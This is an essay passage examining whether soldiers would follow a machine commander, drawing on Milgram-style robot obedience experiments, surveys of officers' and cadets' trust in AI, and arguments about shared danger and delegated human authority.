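A machine could plausibly be persistent. If enemy guns covered the river road, a program could send the reserve along the track instead, call for engineers when mud blocked the track, and keep looking for a way through until Thursday night. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* would call this "artificial agency", meaning behaviour that looks goal-directed but derives from objectives that people programmed or trained into the system. But the origin of a goal doesn't show whether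 anyone is driven by it, because the lieutenant colonel's goal also came from someone else, and years of training shaped the officer's determination to achieve it.

A more important difference is that the officer has something to lose, perhaps friends or their own life, and the program apparently does not. Having something to lose often keeps people going when they are exhausted or afraid. A program doesn't get exhausted or afraid, so it may be just as persistent without it.

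A stake also affects when a commander gives up. An officer who knows the soldiers may call off an attack because the losses have become unbearable, while a program with badly chosen values might lose the whole battalion trying to take a bridge that no longer mattered. But an officer whose promotion depends on taking the bridge may also attack for too long. Armies need commanders who stop at the right time, and they can test for that in exercises without knowing whether the commander has anything to lose. Someone who still insists that a commander must have a stake is probably making a moral demand, that soldiers' deaths ought to matter to whoever orders them to fight, which a machine could fail to meet and still win.

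### Obeying a robot

A machine's ability to move people to act is harder to assess from its performance alone, because it depends on how they respond. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram found that many people would give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to continue. Several researchers have adapted his method to robots.

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues had people change the extensions of computer files, a deliberately tedious job, for up to 80 minutes. The World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), by two of the researchers, explains that participants heard twice and read once that they could leave whenever they liked. The experimenter was either a 27-year-old man in a lab coat or a 58 cm humanoid robot with a childlike voice, controlled by a hidden operator.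 Anyone who tried to stop heard up to four increasingly insistent prompts, ending with "The experiment requires that you continue." Some participants argued with the robot or offered it compromises. Others thought it might be broken but carried on.

Konrad Maj and colleagues at SWPS University in Poland published a similar file-renaming experiment in 2025 with Pepper, a larger humanoid robot. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021), Haring, Satterfield and colleagues had 60 civilians and 91 U.S. Air Force Academy cadets look for hostile vehicles in blurry radar images. Participants could practise until they felt ready for a test, but the first four times they tried to move on, a human or robot coach urged them to keep practising.

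An earlier experiment by Maj and two of the same colleagues followed Milgram's more closely. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, a robot told 20 people, and a professor told 20 others, to press ten buttons that supposedly gave another person increasingly strong shocks.

| Experiment | Measure | Human in charge | Robot in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cormier and colleagues | Continued to the end | 86% | 46% |
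| SWPS University | Obeyed | 75% | 63% |
| Haring and colleagues, civilians | Extra practice | 21.5 minutes | 9.7 minutes |
| Haring and colleagues, cadets | Extra practice | 27.6 minutes | 9.3 minutes |
| Science in Poland | Pressed all ten buttons | 90% | 90% |

People obeyed robots to a surprising extent, but in most of the experiments they obeyed humans more. The shock experiment found no difference, though with 20 people in each group it could easily have missed a moderate one.

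Making the robot more imposing didn't seem to help. Cadets practised no more for a robot about six feet tall than for a disc-shaped one based on a vacuum cleaner. Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please continue, we need more data*, also found no effect of the robot's body, and suggest that its perceived authority matters more. This might help explain the cadets' results. Their human coach was a fourth-year cadet and most of them were probably in their first year, so military training may have taught them to respect a rank that the robots didn't have. Haring and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

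Obedience is also a poor measure of effort. In the SWPS experiment, people working under the robot renamed an average of 224 files, compared with 355 under the human. Haring and colleagues' participants, however, searched the images about as accurately for a robot as for a person. Effort matters a great deal in mission command, which relies on subordinates to do more than the order literally requires. A company that went to the ford on a program's orders but then did the minimum might not hold it for long.

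Some people are happy for a machine to direct their work. *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) found that a robot could allocate manufacturing tasks better than a human worker, and that people preferred to let it. Software also directs people every day in the minotaur teams of warehouses and trucking. But those workers could lose wages if they refuse, so their compliance doesn't show that they accept the software's authority.

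### What officers and cadets trust

Studies of soldiers have mostly measured their trust in AI as a tool or an adviser. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer rated nine imaginary AI systems with randomly varied features for use in a large war. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. It was 0.58 for systems that would save at most two soldiers and 0.47 for those that would kill the most civilians.

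So the officers' trust depended on results as well as on human control. One of them wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but the averages suggest that such absolute views were not typical. Writing for Brookings about what appears to be the same survey, Lushenko reports nearly 100 good responses and warns that they don't represent the U.S. military as a whole. The officers answered three years ago, and today's systems may have led them to trust AI more or less than they did then.

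*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a newer experiment that measured behaviour. In it, 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, did the aircraft-identification task that Horowitz and Kahn had earlier given to the public. After a first guess, each cadet received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change the answer. Cadets changed it about equally often, 6.5% of the time for the AI and 6.1% for the human. The adviser's testing and training made more difference. Cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time if the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and 4.6% if it hadn't.

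When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for members of the public of similar age and education. They were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' resistance to bad advice, but the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so other differences could have contributed.

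These findings are encouraging for an army that wants its officers to use AI sensibly. They are weaker evidence about whether people would follow a machine commander, because cadets who can ignore advice without penalty are in a different position from soldiers under orders.

### From dull tasks to mortal danger

Participants who obeyed the robot in the file-renaming experiments lost about an hour. A soldier ordered to hold the ford may be killed, and people who obey a robot during a boring task may not obey one when their lives are at risk. The request in the shock experiment was more serious, but the supposed danger was to somebody else.

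Laboratory experiments could also underestimate obedience. Soldiers can't leave whenever they like, a court can punish them for refusing, and they may go forward because their friends are going, whoever gave the order. The experiments leave out the main reason to refuse and several strong reasons to obey, so nobody can predict obedience in battle just by adjusting their percentages.

Evidence from more dangerous situations is limited and mixed. Science in Poland mentions research on fire evacuations in which most people followed a robot towards a dark room with no visible exit. But they presumably thought it was leading them to safety, whereas a commander sometimes has to send people into danger. Lushenko cites a study by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider in which soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire. The soldiers seemed to want a human involved when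 lives depended on it, although they weren't choosing a commander.

An army could get better evidence from exercises. It could give two similar companies the same plan, tell one that an officer wrote it and the other that a program did, and compare how far they marched through the night and how much they improvised when the plan failed. That would test soldiers' willingness to endure hardship and take initiative, but still not their willingness to die.

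### Sharing the danger

Many soldiers would say that troops follow leaders who share their risks. Ridgway's appearances in the snow and mud were an example, and much of an officer's personal authority comes from such conduct. Mark McCallum, writing for the Australian military website The Forge, suspects that people whose lives are at risk will prefer "established social bonds of trust and shared consequence" to confidence in a machine's software.

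Sharing a risk can persuade people in several ways. A captain who crosses the river with the company gives the soldiers evidence that the crossing is survivable, since the captain presumably wants to live. The captain also shows them how to act while afraid, and makes the order fairer by accepting the same danger. A program can't easily do any of this. The army could put its computer in the leading boat, but with another copy running at brigade headquarters, the program would lose very little if the boat sank.

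One reply is that soldiers already take orders from people who share none of their danger. Staff officers far from the front write most of a division's orders, and few privates ever meet the general who signs them. This reply is stronger for generals than for captains, because a distant general's order usually reaches soldiers through someone who is going with them. Physical presence seems to matter in the laboratory too. In 2024, Dolinski reported a Milgram-style experiment, with 40 people in each of four conditions, in which participants were more obedient when the experimenter was physically present. A program could therefore take over much of a headquarters' work without weakening the bond between soldiers and their immediate leaders, but replacing those leaders would be much riskier.

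Soldiers might also prefer a commander that loses fewer of them. Suppose a company of 100 loses an average of six soldiers in a certain kind of attack under a human commander and four under a program. That is a good reason to want the program, but soldiers would find it hard to see the difference for themselves. If the deaths were independent of one another, a company led by the program would still lose more soldiers than one led by a human about one time in five. The army would have to show soldiers records from many operations, and they would have to believe the records. McCallum points out that soldiers' trust in one another already depends partly on institutions that train, test and qualify people, and thinks machines will probably need something similar. The West Point cadets' response to evidence of testing suggests this could work.

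The fact that a program saves lives on average is less persuasive to the soldiers who have to stay behind. If a platoon must hold a ford while the others withdraw, its chance of survival may be poor under any commander. An officer can stay with the platoon, while a program could at most explain why the order was necessary. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, found that participants who changed their minds cited their own reasoning rather than blind faith in the machine, so a good explanation might help, though perhaps not enough.

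A force made up entirely of machines wouldn't need a commander to motivate it. Lacey's drones, for example, would attack without encouragement. But Lacey also expects that soldiers may eventually have to take and hold ground, and then somebody will have to persuade them to do it.

### Orders in a human's name

Drivers must stop at a red traffic light because the law requires it, even though the light has no authority of its own. An army could give a program's orders the same standing. If the brigade commander ordered every company to follow the program's instructions, a captain who ignored them would be disobeying the brigade commander. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* also accepts that machines may exercise authority that people have delegated to them.

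An arrangement like this could make an order binding only within the limits of what the human had authorised. Soldiers would need to know those limits and be able to check that an order had come from the program, since an enemy who had broken into the network could also send orders. They would still have to refuse a manifestly unlawful order, whether a human or the program had issued it.

Human backing probably also makes people more willing to follow a machine. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes a University of Toronto experiment in which 32 people were more likely to trust a robot's help when it assisted a human in charge than when it was in charge itself. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites research suggesting that people may not accept a robot's authority to punish them, which would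 matter for discipline in a battalion. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes Cormier and colleagues, who observe that participants may transfer the robot's authority to a person behind it.

But a human's endorsement doesn't give a machine the human's full authority. In Haring and colleagues' experiments, a human experimenter introduced the robot as the coach, yet the cadets still did only about a third as much extra practice for it as for the human coach. How closely the human is involved in the order may matter a great deal. Soldiers have much more reason to follow the program's plan if their captain has read it, would have rejected a bad one and is going to the ford with them than if a general approved the software last month.

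Many people pressed all ten buttons for a robot, so an army should worry about too much obedience as well as too little. Refusing may be especially hard for officers. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (2025) found that officer cadets who disobeyed a human's orders felt less strongly than civilians that the action was their own, even when they disobeyed to help someone. In Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke's podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Adam Henschke argues that armies could train soldiers to question a machine's commands, as they already train them in the law of war. Lushenko adds that cadets can also learn to trust machine direction, so training could have the opposite effect.

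In the same podcast, Sparrow imagines asking a soldier at a checkpoint in an occupied town what they are doing there, and hearing "A computer told me to be here." Sparrow thinks this would seriously harm the army's standing with the local people. If there were a human authority behind the program, the soldier could truthfully name a commander instead, but that answer would be much better only if the commander also knew why the soldier was there.
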